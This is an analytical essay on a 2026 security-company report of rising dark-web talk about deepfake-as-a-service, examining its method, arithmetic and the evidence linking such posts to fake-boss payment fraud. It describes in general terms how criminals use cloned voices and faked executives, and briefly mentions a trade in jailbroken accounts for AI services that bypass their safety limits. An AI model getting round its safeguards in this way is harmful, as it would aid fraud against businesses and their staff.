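# The June 2026 Report of a 39% Rise in Dark-Web Talk of "Deepfake as a Service"

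## What the report counted and what the 39% means

Dark-web forums and Telegram channels had 39% more posts about "deepfake as a service" in the first five months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The figure comes from *Deepfake-as-a-service discussions top all of 2025 in just 5 months* (2026), a short report that the security company NordStellar published in June. NordStellar warned that the trend might point to a new wave of fraud against businesses, in which criminals support a false payment request with AI-generated audio or video of someone an employee trusts, often the boss.

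The 39% figure measures a rise in dark-web talk about "deepfake as a service." Whether more talk means more fraud is contested, and it is hard to judge without knowing what NordStellar counted and which two periods it compared.

### The terms

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The two techniques that matter most for fraud at work are voice cloning and face swapping. Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a person's voice from a recording. Face swapping replaces one face with another in an image or video, and some tools can do it during a live call.

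The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only through anonymising software. NordStellar uses the term more loosely and also counts channels on Telegram, a messaging app that anyone can install. There is some reason to count the two together. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, reports that criminals now rarely operate only on the dark web and combine it with encrypted messaging apps. Forums remain the usual way in for beginners, who find tutorials, advertisements and recruiters there.

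In cybercrime as a service, criminals rent tools or labour to other criminals. In a typical case that Europol describes, seven Latvian nationals, arrested in October 2025, ran at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and rented out the phone numbers. Customers used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or bank details). Customers did not need to know how to run the equipment, which the seven could profit from without defrauding anyone themselves.

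Deepfake as a service (DFaaS) applies the same business model to fakes. People sell or rent ready-made deepfake tools, or finished deepfakes, to buyers who can't or won't make their own. NordStellar's category covers voice cloning, face swapping, synthetic videos and virtual cameras (software that feeds a prepared or altered picture into a video call as though it came from the webcam). It also includes fake documents and synthetic profiles, so it is broader than its name suggests. A forged passport scan, for example, is not a deepfake in the ordinary sense. It is much more useful for passing an identity check, the "know your customer" (KYC) procedure by which a bank or exchange confirms who is opening an account, than for impersonating a finance director on a call. NordStellar gives a single total for the whole category, so we can't tell what share of the posts concern voices and faces.

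Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. The FBI uses the term as a category in its loss statistics. A fake-boss scam, or CEO fraud, is the form of BEC in which the criminal impersonates an executive. Coverage of the report often wrongly treated the two as the same. *Service Disruptions from Deepfakes Soar* (2026), a nearly word-for-word reprint of NordStellar's press release on the trade site Manufacturing.net, presents "fake boss" scams as the everyday name for BEC. NordStellar's own report cites three of the FBI's examples of BEC, and only one involves a boss, a chief executive who asks an assistant to buy gift cards. The other two are a supplier's supposed change of bank account and false wire instructions in a property deal.

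### The company and its expert

Nord Security, the company behind the NordVPN privacy service, sells a monitoring product called NordStellar to other businesses. The NordVPN team first used it as an internal tool, according to TechRadar's *NordVPN releases B2B offering*. On 17 August 2026 the company moved it under a sister brand, NordLayer, and renamed it "NordLayer Intelligence by NordStellar". NordLayer told customers that the product and the team were the same. Anything the team has published since then therefore carries the NordLayer name.

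The product monitors for a customer's leaked passwords, exposed data and imitators. NordLayer lists the main console at $5,000 a year, but the final price depends on how many email addresses, domains and other items the customer wants monitored. A separately priced add-on finds websites, accounts and apps that impersonate the customer's brand and has them taken down. NordLayer's *Dark web monitoring* sales page advertises coverage of more than 40,000 sources, including forums, Telegram channels, criminal marketplaces and the blogs where ransomware gangs name their victims.

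The company that counted the posts also sells a remedy. Its June report recommends monitoring the dark web for leaked company information as "a critical step" against deepfake-assisted fraud. It also recommends staff training and more time for employees to question urgent requests, neither of which requires a subscription. The company's commercial interest doesn't suggest that anyone invented the numbers, but it makes it worth checking which ones the company put in the headline and which it left out.

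TechRadar's headline on the June report referred to "experts" who feared a wave of fake-boss scams, but NordStellar's report quotes only one, Vakaris Noreika, whom the company introduces as a "cybersecurity expert". He is also its head of product, so he shares the company's interest in the findings he interpreted. He is given that title in the company's August announcement and in Electronics Media's *NordStellar introduces brand protection to help companies combat fraud and impersonation*, where he presents the add-on. Noreika explains the rise by saying that generative AI has made deepfakes quicker to produce and more realistic, and that selling them as a service lets people without technical skill use them. He may well be right, but this is his interpretation, because the company counted posts and did not measure why people wrote them. Noreika himself says only that AI "likely" accelerated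 the growth.

### How NordStellar counted

NordStellar's platform collects posts from dark-web forums and a set of Telegram channels. For this study, the company counted the posts from 2024, 2025 and January to May 2026 in six categories of cybercrime as a service: deepfakes, denial-of-service attacks, malware, phishing, ransomware and stealers.

NordStellar does not explain whether it categorizes posts by keyword, with text-classification software or by human review, or whether an advertisement that a seller posts in ten channels counts once or ten times. It also describes the same tally in three ways, as posts "on deepfakes", as discussions "about deepfake fraud" and as "deepfake-as-a-service discussions". These descriptions would cover different sets of posts. For example, someone who complains that a face-swapping tool crashed or shares a news story about an arrest is discussing deepfakes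 but not offering a service.

NordStellar concedes part of this in its notes on method: "The data shows discussion volume, not necessarily active services." It then partly qualifies the concession by claiming that sustained high volume is a reliable indicator of market activity. The company offers no evidence for that claim, though much of the case for and against the warning depends on it.

Two months later, NordLayer's *Cybercrime discussions are moving toward Telegram, new research finds* (2026) added a more damaging caveat. The same team analysed the same period, January 2024 to May 2026, and this time stated its sources, which were 86 forums and 1,890 Telegram channels. The company also disclosed that it had not followed a fixed set of channels through all three years, as new sources appeared and police seized others or their owners closed them. It warned that comparisons between years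 therefore mix changes in activity with changes in the sources. The June report has no such warning, though its 39% figure is a comparison between years. The August study covers the June report's six categories plus malicious AI tools. The company does not state that both studies drew on the same pool of sources, but they very likely did, since they used the same platform and covered the same months.

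The August study also found the talk shifting toward Telegram, whose share of posts, averaged over the seven categories, rose from 28% in 2025 to 45% in early 2026. That average gives each category equal weight, regardless of how many posts it has. Noreika attributes the shift to police pressure on forums, which scatters their users. Noreika says sellers who spent years building a reputation on one forum have to start again on the next, but don't need to make that investment on Telegram.

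The move to Telegram probably doesn't explain the rise in deepfake posts by itself, if those posts followed the average split between forums and Telegram. In that case, Telegram posts would have grown more than fivefold, from about 15 a month in 2025 to about 83 in early 2026, but forum posts would also have grown two and a half times, from about 40 to about 102. The average split may not fit deepfakes, and the list of forums also changed, so this calculation only makes it less likely that the move to Telegram was the sole cause.

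### The arithmetic

Compare the Cloud's *Dark web deepfake-as-a-service posts up 39% in five months* (2026) reports that NordStellar counted 924 DFaaS posts from January to May 2026 and 663 in all of 2025. The first count is 1.39 times the second, or "39% more".

But the 39% figure greatly understates the rise in the rate of posting, because it compares a twelve-month total with a five-month total. The 663 posts in the first period average about 55 a month, and the 924 in the second average about 185. The monthly rate in early 2026 was thus 3.3 times the average rate of the year before, an increase of about 234%.

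The 39% figure is easy to misread. TechRadar's headline for Fadilpašić (2026), *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations*, gives the percentage but not the periods it compares. The company's press release, as reprinted by Manufacturing.net, is little clearer. It describes posts as "surging 39 percent in the first five months of 2026", which most people would take to mean growth over the same months a year earlier. Only the next clause, which says that posts had already passed the 2025 total, indicates that the comparison is with all of 2025.

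NordStellar's text does not give the count for January to May 2025, which a true year-on-year figure would need. Those five months cannot have had more than the 663 posts counted for all of 2025, so the year-on-year rise was at least 39%. It was exactly 39% only if nobody posted on the subject from June to December 2025. If the 2025 posts were spread evenly over the year, the first five months had about 276 of them, and the rise was the 234% given above.

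The numbers behind the percentage are also small. The 2026 count comes to about six posts a day across all the sources NordStellar monitors, up from fewer than two. If the June report used the pool of sources that the company described in August, that is less than one post for every two sources in five months. With so few posts, a small number of people could produce a surge. At the 2025 pace, NordStellar would have counted about 276 posts in the five months, so the excess is about 650, or a little over four a day. Five new sellers who each posted one advertisement a day could account for all of it. There is no evidence that this happened, and the rise could just as well have come from hundreds of people who each posted once or twice.

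### Deepfakes beside the other categories

NordStellar compared its deepfake count with counts for five other categories. Denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks flood a website or network with traffic to knock it offline. Malware is any harmful software. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data for extortion, and stealers copy passwords and other data from infected computers. The table gives figures from NordStellar and Compare the Cloud. The 2025 totals for denial-of-service and malware posts, marked "about", and the projections for deepfakes and for all six categories together were calculated from NordStellar's percentages.

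| Category | Posts in 2025 | Posts, Jan–May 2026 | Share of 2025 total reached by May | Change 2024 to 2025 | Projected change 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 663 | 924 | 139% | not given | +234% |
| Denial of service | about 2,490 | 2,862 | 115% | +23% | +176% |
| Malware | about 2,550 | 1,454 | 57% | +33% | +37% |
| Phishing | not given | not given | 53% | −24% | +27% |
| Ransomware | not given | not given | 51% | −9% | +22% |
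| Stealers | not given | not given | 35% | −56% | −16% |
| All six | 9,234 | 6,866 | 74% | not given | +78% |

Deepfake posts grew fastest, and their share of all posts rose from about 7% in 2025 to 13% in early 2026, but they were still a minor subject. Denial-of-service posts were three times as numerous and grew almost as fast. NordStellar wrote that deepfake discussions "led the increase", which is true of percentage growth but not of the number of posts added. Across the six categories, criminals wrote about 600 more posts a month in early 2026 than in 2025. About 365 of those concerned denial of service and about 130 concerned deepfakes, so the company could have led with the rise in denial-of-service posts instead.

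The comparison also offers a rough check on the effect of the changing pool of sources. If NordStellar had simply been watching more channels in 2026, posts of every kind should have increased, and they did. The other five categories together rose by two thirds, from about 714 posts a month to about 1,188. Even if better coverage caused that whole increase, deepfake posts, at 3.3 times their old rate, would still have doubled relative to the rest. The check fails if the new sources had a different mix of subjects from the old ones. Because the deepfake count is so small, a few added channels devoted to face swapping or forged documents would be enough to distort the result. Still, the check suggests that coverage alone is unlikely to explain the rise, and that 3.3 may overstate how much the talk itself grew.

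### The projection and the missing year

NordStellar also projected its figures to the end of the year. "If the current pace holds", the company wrote, DFaaS posts in 2026 will come to roughly 3.3 times the total for 2025. The method is to multiply the five-month count by twelve fifths: 924 becomes about 2,218, which is 3.3 times 663. NordStellar's projections for the other categories fit the same formula. (This is why phishing can have reached only 53% of its 2025 total and yet be on course to rise. Five months are 42% of a year, so any category above 42% by the end of May is ahead of last year's pace.)

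The projection therefore only restates the same ratio of 3.3 as a forecast. It assumes that each of the seven remaining months will bring as many posts as the average month so far, about 185. That would be too high if posts surged briefly in the spring, and too low if the monthly count was still climbing in May. NordStellar tracked its posts month by month, according to Compare the Cloud, so the company could tell which is closer to the truth, but its text gives only the totals.

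Part of the forecast holds even if posting slows. If posting fell back in June to the 2025 average of 55 a month and stayed there, 2026 would end with about 1,310 posts, twice the total for 2025. If posting stopped entirely on 1 June, the 2026 total would still be 39% higher than 2025's. It is uncertain whether 2026 will end at double the 2025 count or at more than triple.

NordStellar has not published a later count that would narrow this down. In August it reposted the June report with the same figures under the new brand, as NordLayer's *Deepfake-as-a-service discussions top all of 2025 in just 5 months* (2026). The August study of Telegram also stops at May, and its text has no separate total for deepfakes.

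The more serious gap is in the 2024 data. NordStellar says it retrieved counts for that year in every category, but its text reports how only five of the six changed between 2024 and 2025, omitting deepfakes, the subject of the report. Neither the reprinted press release nor the August repost gives the missing figure.

The omission matters because a 39% rise means something different after an unusually quiet year than after a normal one, and the number of posts in these categories can change sharply within a year. In 2025, stealer posts fell by 56% while malware posts grew by 33%. If deepfake posts had grown as malware posts did, there would have been about 500 of them in 2024, and the surge of 2026 would be the steepest part of a rise that had already begun. If they had fallen as stealer posts did, there would have been about 1,500 in 2024, or 126 a month. The pace of early 2026 would then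 be some 47% above that of 2024, which is still an increase but looks much more like a market recovering from a bad year than a new one growing quickly.

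## The case that the rise points to more fake-boss scams

A rise in dark-web talk matters to a business only if more fraud follows. NordStellar thinks it might. The company's reasons, combined with those of police and regulators, form a chain of four steps:

1. Generative AI makes fake voices and faces cheaper to produce and more convincing.
2. Sellers package the tools, so buyers need no technical skill.
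3. More criminals can therefore impersonate executives by voice and video.
4. Employees obey, because the request is urgent and seems to come from someone they know.

On this argument, a surge in posts is an early sign of fraud, since sellers have to find customers before the customers can defraud anyone. The argument requires only that a fair number of people who couldn't have made a usable fake last year can rent one this year, even if some posts never lead to a sale and some sales never lead to a theft.

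### Cheaper fakes, ready to use

Vakaris Noreika, the NordStellar expert, argues for every step of the case. On the technology, he says it is now easier than ever to make audio or video without "the usual telltale signs of AI generation".

US agencies had come to a similar view by the end of 2024. That November, FinCEN (2024), the financial-crime unit of the US Treasury, told banks in an alert that generative AI had "greatly reduced the resources required to produce high-quality synthetic content". A month later, the FBI's public notice *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that these tools save criminals time and effort, and correct human errors that might otherwise expose a fraud. The FBI's annual report on 2025, quoted in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, called AI-made content "increasingly difficult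 to detect and easier to make".

This step is the easiest to accept because anyone can try the tools. The security company Group-IB and the broadcaster Channel News Asia cloned a journalist's voice on a public platform. Group-IB says a convincing clone can take as little as ten seconds of recorded speech, which a company webinar or conference talk would easily supply.

There is also broad agreement that AI lets less skilled people commit crimes. Europol writes that cybercriminals can "lower the barrier to entry" as AI tools become more accessible. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, finds that AI widens the range of people who can do work that once took more time, skill or outside help. But both are writing about criminal AI in general, which includes chatbots that draft phishing emails and debug code. Someone would have to count the sellers of deepfakes in particular to find out whether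 there are any, and whether there are more than before.

### What Group-IB and Halcyon counted

Group-IB, which sells threat intelligence and fraud protection, came closest to doing that. For its white paper *Weaponized AI*, its analysts collected more than 300 dark-web posts from 2022 to September 2025 that referred to both "deepfake" and "KYC", the identity check. They counted the distinct usernames behind the posts and found 7 in 2022, 15 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. The increase from 15 to 50 is the 233% growth that the company reports for deepfake as a service. By September 2025 it had found 53 usernames for that year and projected 76 for the full year, 52% more than in 2024.

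A seller who advertises every day adds many posts but only one username, so counting usernames avoids one weakness of counting posts. Group-IB reasons that a deepfake service usually trades under a single name, even across several forums, so the number of names is a fair guide to the number of services. If so, the growth in 2024 came from more sellers, not just busier ones.

NordStellar gave no count for 2024, so its figures can't show whether the 2026 surge was only a recovery from a slump in 2025. Group-IB found 35 more usernames in the first nine months of 2025 than in all of 2024, a 233% rise, which suggests that 2025 wasn't a slump. This evidence is thin, because 35 usernames is a small increase and the number of posts can fall even as the number of usernames grows.

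The search term is a more serious limit. By requiring "KYC", Group-IB selected posts about getting past identity checks at banks and exchanges. The count would miss someone who sold cloned voices for calls to finance departments and never mentioned KYC. Group-IB therefore found a growing trade in deepfakes for a different crime from the one NordStellar warned about.

The two crimes are connected, which makes Group-IB's count more relevant than it first seems. A criminal who persuades an employee to send money needs an account to receive it. FinCEN's analysis of banks' reports shows that criminals have opened accounts with identities probably made by generative AI, then used the accounts to collect and launder the proceeds of other frauds. Some of those frauds tricked victims into authorising payments, as fake-boss scams do. A forged passport could therefore help a fake-boss scammer open an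 account to receive the money.

Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, reported the steepest increase. Cynthia Kaiser, its head of ransomware research and a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, presented the figures on 2 June 2026 at the Infosecurity Europe conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, her team analysed 4,000 entries, 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. Posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, a 39-fold increase.

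The timing fits that of NordStellar's surge, which began no later than the spring of 2026. The subject fits less well, because Halcyon counted four kinds of product: language models adapted for crime, deepfakes and other tools for identity fraud, AI-assisted malware, and stolen or "jailbroken" accounts with ordinary AI services (jailbreaking bypasses a service's safety limits). The accounts made up most of what was on offer, with a stolen ChatGPT login starting at ten cents. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) gives a separate figure for deepfakes, so the 39-fold increase can't be taken as a measure of growth in deepfake sales. Halcyon does link the voice and video tools directly to fraud against companies, since Kaiser listed BEC among their uses.

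The number of posts a company finds depends heavily on how widely it searches. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 22 million illicit posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of 2026, while NordStellar found 924 about deepfake services in five months. Flashpoint also reports that criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own machines and have less need to ask for help or buy services in public. If that is also true of deepfakes, the number of posts could understate how many people use them. Sellers would also matter less to the argument, since some criminals would be able to make fakes without renting a service.

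### The precedent of phishing kits and ransomware

The argument that more sellers will lead to more attackers is based on two precedents. In both cases, according to this argument, criminals turned a skilled crime into a rental business, and many more people took it up.

The first business was phishing. To steal bank passwords, a criminal once had to build a copy of the bank's website and write emails that would lead the bank's customers there. A phishing kit supplies both. Group-IB describes a Spanish-speaking group, the GXC Team, that charged $150 to $900 for kits imitating more than 36 Spanish banks, government agencies and other organisations. For $500 a month, buyers also got an Android program that intercepted the one-time codes banks send by text message. Group-IB linked the group to at least 250 phishing sites before Spain's Guardia Civil broke it up in October 2025. Group-IB judged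 that the group's tools weren't technically advanced. Buyers paid to avoid doing the work themselves, which is also why a ready-made deepfake appeals to criminals.

Ransomware services go further and rent out almost everything the crime requires. Their developers provide the malware, and their customers, called affiliates, carry out the attacks. Europol reports that the most open services let "almost anyone" sign up. Phobos, a service that has since declined, let affiliates tailor their attacks with minimal technical expertise. A service may also offer networks of infected computers to deliver the malware, a website for threatening to publish victims' data, negotiators to handle the ransom and a way to launder the money. The developers take a share of each ransom. Qilin, one of the leading services in 2025, leaves its affiliates 80% to 85%.

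Ransomware has grown under this system. Searchlight Cyber's *Ransomware Groups Claimed Record Number of Victims in 2025* (2026) reports that gangs named 30% more victims on their dark-web sites in 2025 than in 2024. *Record ransomware surge as 7,458 victims named in 2025* (Williams, 2026) adds that Searchlight Cyber identified 124 active groups in 2025, 73 of them new.

These figures are consistent with a wider pool of attackers but don't prove that the pool grew. Europol found that ransomware operations are often short-lived and soon rebrand, and that the same administrators and affiliates turn up in several of them. Many of the 73 new groups may therefore consist of experienced criminals under new names. The number of victims could also rise because existing attackers work faster. The way the services operate is better evidence for the precedent, since they recruit openly and take over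 tasks that an unskilled person couldn't perform.

NordStellar counted 9,251 ransomware cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to *Ransomware attacks showed a 45 percent increase in 2025*, 1001rss' copy of a news item on the findings. In the same year, NordStellar's count of posts about ransomware as a service fell by 9%. The ransomware precedent still supports the claim that rental services can spread a crime, but it gives little reason to treat the volume of talk as a forecast.

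Unlike a ransomware affiliate, who can rent nearly everything, someone who rents a voice clone for a fake-boss scam must also learn who in the company can make payments and what sort of request would look normal. NordStellar says that advanced BEC campaigns "rely on extensive research", with criminals sometimes waiting until the target is expecting an invoice. NordStellar could reply that other sellers offer much of the rest, including stolen passwords for company mailboxes and false identities for bank accounts. A newcomer could assemble the parts, but that takes more effort and judgement than signing up with Phobos did.

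### Official warnings about deepfaked executives

The FBI described faked executives years before NordStellar's report. *Business Email Compromise*, a February 2022 notice, covers complaints received between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic had moved many meetings online. In one version of the scam, the criminal broke into the email account of a chief executive or finance director and invited employees to a video meeting. The employees saw a still picture of the boss, with no sound or with "deep fake" audio. The criminal claimed the video or sound wasn't working and gave the payment instructions in the meeting's chat or a follow-up email.

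An FBI notice from December 2024 lists "real time video chats with alleged company executives, law enforcement, or other authority figures" among criminals' uses of AI video. The notice gives no number of cases. Its examples of cloned voices involve relatives in distress and access to bank accounts, and it mentions company executives only under video.

The FBI's annual report on 2025, the first to include a section on AI, mentions cloned executives' voices. SecureWorld's *FBI* explains how they fit into business email compromise (BEC). An employee receives an email with wire instructions, then a call that seems to come from the chief executive or finance chief and confirms them. Press accounts differ on how firmly the FBI stated this. CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026) says fraudsters can use voice cloning to demand wire payments, while iTnews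 describes it as already in use.

FinCEN is more cautious, saying in its alert that criminals have "reportedly" used generative AI to impersonate executives and get large transfers. It cites other agencies' papers and news stories from CNN and CNBC for this claim. FinCEN uses its own data, the reports that banks file about suspicious activity, mostly to discuss false identity documents. This doesn't mean faked executives are rare, because a bank examines the documents a customer submits but can't see a video call inside a customer's company, and the transfer that follows comes from an employee authorised to make it.

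NordStellar cites Europol alongside the two US agencies as describing fake voices and video of executives, but Europol's 2026 assessment is less specific. It credits generative AI with "enhanced realism" in BEC and CEO fraud, which could mean a cloned voice or just a more fluent email. Europol based this judgement on intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, so it reflects actual crimes. But that intelligence is mainly qualitative and can't show how common the practice is.

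More recent evidence confirms that criminals are trying it. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) covers a Gartner survey which found that 41% of chief information security officers had experienced deepfake attacks in the previous year. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that US authorities charged three people in November 2026 over an alleged scheme using faked executives and lawyers. The survey is the best guide to how common attempts are, but a single year's result can't show an increase, and a deepfake attack on a company need not involve a fake boss.

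### Why an employee would obey

Noreika says that even employees who know about these scams can find it daunting to stop and check a superior's request when a deadline is close. Group-IB adds that people instinctively trust a familiar voice, especially in an urgent or emotional situation. Odd phrasing in a phishing email may put the reader on guard, but an employee who gets a phone call in the boss's voice has a reason to believe the request and little time to think about it.

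FinCEN cites a Department of Homeland Security report which argues that deepfakes are dangerous mainly because people tend to believe what they see, so a fake can work without being especially advanced. The report was about disinformation, but the same tendency would help an unskilled scammer who buys a cheap deepfake tool.

It also complicates the argument. If criminals could already manage with a still picture and a story about a broken microphone, the quality of the fake wasn't holding them back, and better fakes would add fewer new frauds than the improvement in the technology suggests. They should help criminals most against employees who would have doubted an email and asked to speak to the boss, because a cloned voice can now answer them.

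### Which steps are observed and which are inferred

Direct observation shows that deepfakes have improved and that people are selling them. There is fairly good evidence that the number of sellers increased through 2025, but only for deepfakes aimed at identity checks. For 2026, there are only counts of posts, so a rise in sellers has to be inferred.

Criminals' use of faked executives is also an observation, supported by complaints to the FBI. The claim that *more* criminals now do this because they can rent the tools is an inference from falling costs, sellers' advertisements and the history of ransomware. None of the counts links a deepfake rented through an advertisement to a payment by a company.

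Employees sometimes obey a scammer posing as their boss. The inference is that a faked voice or face persuades people who would not believe an email alone, often enough to raise the number of successful frauds.

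## The case that post counts predict little

A sceptic can think that 924 posts predict very little while accepting that deepfakes have improved, that people sell them and that criminals have used them to pose as executives. A post takes almost no effort to write, and the number of posts can rise while the amount of fraud stays the same or falls. Sellers may repeat their adverts, forum members may be discussing the news, and some sellers may be cheats with nothing to sell. The count may also have risen because NordStellar started monitoring more places, sellers started using a fashionable word, or conversations moved from one platform to another. NordStellar's published figures are fairly strong evidence against wider monitoring as the whole explanation, but they do little to confirm or rule out the others.

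### Repeated adverts, news and fashion

NordStellar may count a repeated advert every time it appears, so its totals can't show how many sellers are advertising. On some forums, a small minority of users also writes much of the material. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum, between February 2018 and January 2026. Of the 50,761 accounts, 8.8% wrote 48.4% of the material.

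Different sellers may also be offering the same product. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites research from 2023 on 212 services that sold access to jailbroken chatbots but ran on only eight underlying systems. If deepfake sellers work the same way, many new sellers may be reselling a few old tools. That would still matter, because each reseller can reach new customers, but the change would be smaller than the number of adverts suggests.

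Chatbots have made posting even easier. Hughes and colleagues found forum members using them to produce long explanations of basic topics, apparently to build a reputation. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports complaints about repetitive, machine-written posts in several criminal communities. NordStellar doesn't say whether it filters out such posts.

News coverage is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Hughes and colleagues studied how forum members talked about using voice cloning and deepfaked video to deceive people, and found mostly discussion of reports in the cybersecurity press. This creates a loop in which a security company issues a warning, journalists cover it, forum members discuss the coverage, and another company counts the discussion as a sign of the threat. NordStellar could rule this out by publishing how many of its 924 posts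 offered or requested a service, but it has not done so.

Some posts may even be about deepfakes failing. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026) describes forums full of complaints about the systems banks use to detect deepfakes. "There is no bypass," one user wrote.

A fashionable word can also inflate a count. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote for the security company Trend Micro, reports that countless imitators have used the name of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in March 2023. The two researchers think it very unlikely that any of these imitators share WormGPT's technology. Similarly, a forger who has sold passport scans for years could begin to advertise them as deepfakes. If NordStellar finds posts by searching for that word, its count would then include the forger's adverts for the first time, even though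 the business hadn't changed.

A fashionable topic can attract replies as well as adverts. In the card-fraud communities on Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found that posts mentioning AI drew a median of eight comments, against four for other posts, though they had only 29 AI posts to compare. They found no such difference in the hacking community, where AI was a common subject. NordStellar doesn't say whether it counts replies. But fashion doesn't explain a surge in 2026 well, because "deepfake" was already one of the three most common AI terms in the Dread material, which ends in January 2026.

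### Wider monitoring and moving platforms

Wider monitoring could explain part of the rise in deepfake posts, since posts in the other five categories also rose overall. But posts about stealers were on course to fall by 16%.

That makes it hard to attribute the whole deepfake surge to wider monitoring. If real talk about deepfakes had stayed flat, the 3.3-fold rise would have come entirely from better coverage. If coverage of every other subject had improved equally, real talk about stealers would have had to drop to a quarter of its 2025 level, and talk about phishing and ransomware to less than two fifths. All three declines would have had to happen just as NordStellar's coverage improved.

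The figures still don't rule out that the new sources had an unusually high share of deepfake posts. NordStellar could test for this by recounting posts from only the sources it had monitored throughout.

Movement between platforms is harder to account for, because it can push the count either way. The count would rise if sellers moved from places NordStellar doesn't watch to places it does. It would also rise if a seller who once kept a single advert on a well-known forum now had to post in a dozen Telegram channels to reach the same buyers. The shift to Telegram that NordLayer reported in August makes this plausible, but the company has not published separate forum and Telegram totals for deepfakes.

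The count would fall, or rise too slowly, if sellers moved to places it doesn't cover. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found some evidence of criminal marketplaces reappearing on popular social networks, where customers don't need special software. Hughes and colleagues suggest that some communities may have left the forums for Discord, Telegram or YouTube. NordStellar's figure could therefore be too low as well as too high, which makes it an uncertain guide to how much people are saying about deepfakes overall.

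### Sellers who cheat

The oldest objection to measuring crime by its adverts is that criminals lie to one another. Herley and Florêncio made the classic version of this argument at Microsoft Research in 2009, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. They wanted to explain why sellers on public chat channels offered stolen card numbers for a few dollars or less when the accounts might hold thousands. They argued that many of these sellers were "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing.

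Herley and Florêncio treated these channels as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't. Suppose that quality varies evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will part with an item of quality *q* for any price above *q*, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*. At a price *p*, sellers offer only items of quality *p* or lower, so the average quality is *p*/2. A buyer who knows this will pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Nothing sells at any price, even though every item would sell if buyers could see its quality.

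Real criminal markets don't shut down completely, but cheating acts as a tax on each purchase. Herley and Florêncio illustrate this with a card number that sells for $3.50 and yields $35 if it is genuine. A buyer who insists on doubling the money needs an expected yield of $7. With a share *q* of cheats, 35 × (1 − *q*) = 7, so *q* = 0.8 and four sales in five would be frauds on the buyer. The numbers are hypothetical, and Herley and Florêncio did not measure the rate of cheating. None of the studies they reviewed had recorded a completed sale.

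The missing sales are central to Herley and Florêncio's criticism of inflated estimates. You can't judge, they wrote, "the gold in the mountains from the activity at the shovel store". The security company Symantec had added up the asking prices of the stolen cards it saw advertised, which came to $163 million. It then put the cards' potential worth at $5.3 billion by assuming that criminals would take $350 from every one. Herley and Florêncio compared this with a spam campaign whose 350 million emails advertised $8.75 billion in goods but produced only $2,731.88 in revenue.

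Cheating is still common. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found widespread "exit scams", in which the people who run a marketplace vanish with their customers' funds. Some marketplaces have tried to reassure buyers by banning items known to be worthless. The security company Sophos has examined several kinds of scam that criminals run on one another across forums. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams, mostly fake offers of access to the AI model Claude, from January 2026, when NordStellar's surge period begins.

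A seller can also deliver something that works but isn't what the advert promised. The seller of Xanthorox, a $300-a-month chatbot, claimed to run an uncensored model on its own machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that the chatbot was very probably passing customers' requests to models from major providers such as Google.

Deepfake sellers may be more honest than the card sellers of 2009. A buyer can ask to see a face swap on a live call, but anyone shown a stolen card number can copy it. Ciancaglini and Sancho also believe that reliable providers have crowded out many of the short-lived scams in the wider trade in criminal AI. However, Vakaris Noreika explains the move to Telegram by saying that sellers there don't need to spend years building a reputation. If so, it is also easier to cheat there. NordStellar's totals can't show how common cheating is, because a ripper's advert looks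 much like a genuine one.

Herley and Florêncio also concluded that capable criminals avoid the rippers by forming gangs and dealing repeatedly with people they trust. This leaves the open market to newcomers, cheats and sellers who can't make money from their own goods. On this view, the criminals most likely to steal a large sum with a deepfake of an executive don't shop on the open market, and their activity could grow or shrink without affecting the number of posts.

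### What forum members do with AI

Researchers have also looked at whether criminals who talk about AI go on to use it. The largest study is by Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic, and two of the researchers analysed 3,203 threads in detail.

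The researchers found plenty of curiosity but little success. Novices got few useful results from AI coding tools, and people who could already program used them mainly to save time. The topic that covered voice cloning had few threads and stayed fairly stable. Some members discussed using deepfakes to verify accounts, and one romance scammer described answering victims with a cloned voice and occasionally a deepfaked video call. But talk of using deepfakes in fraud against businesses was "largely speculative". The researchers would have expected a real breakthrough to produce a visible trade in tools and guides, but they saw no such trade.

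This is good evidence about open forums up to the end of 2025, though it has gaps on deepfakes. The search terms included "AI", "generative" and "model" but neither "deepfake" nor "voice cloning", so the search could have missed a plain advert for face swapping. The researchers couldn't see invitation-only groups, and they suspect that more professional gangs commit the deepfake fraud that defenders report.

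The study's evidence is weaker for 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July and reported that criminals had taken up Claude for coding in large numbers. They didn't report a surge in deepfake services. But they analysed only 575 threads for this update, most of which a language model had picked out as discussions of AI-assisted coding, so they could easily have missed a surge of the size that NordStellar counted.

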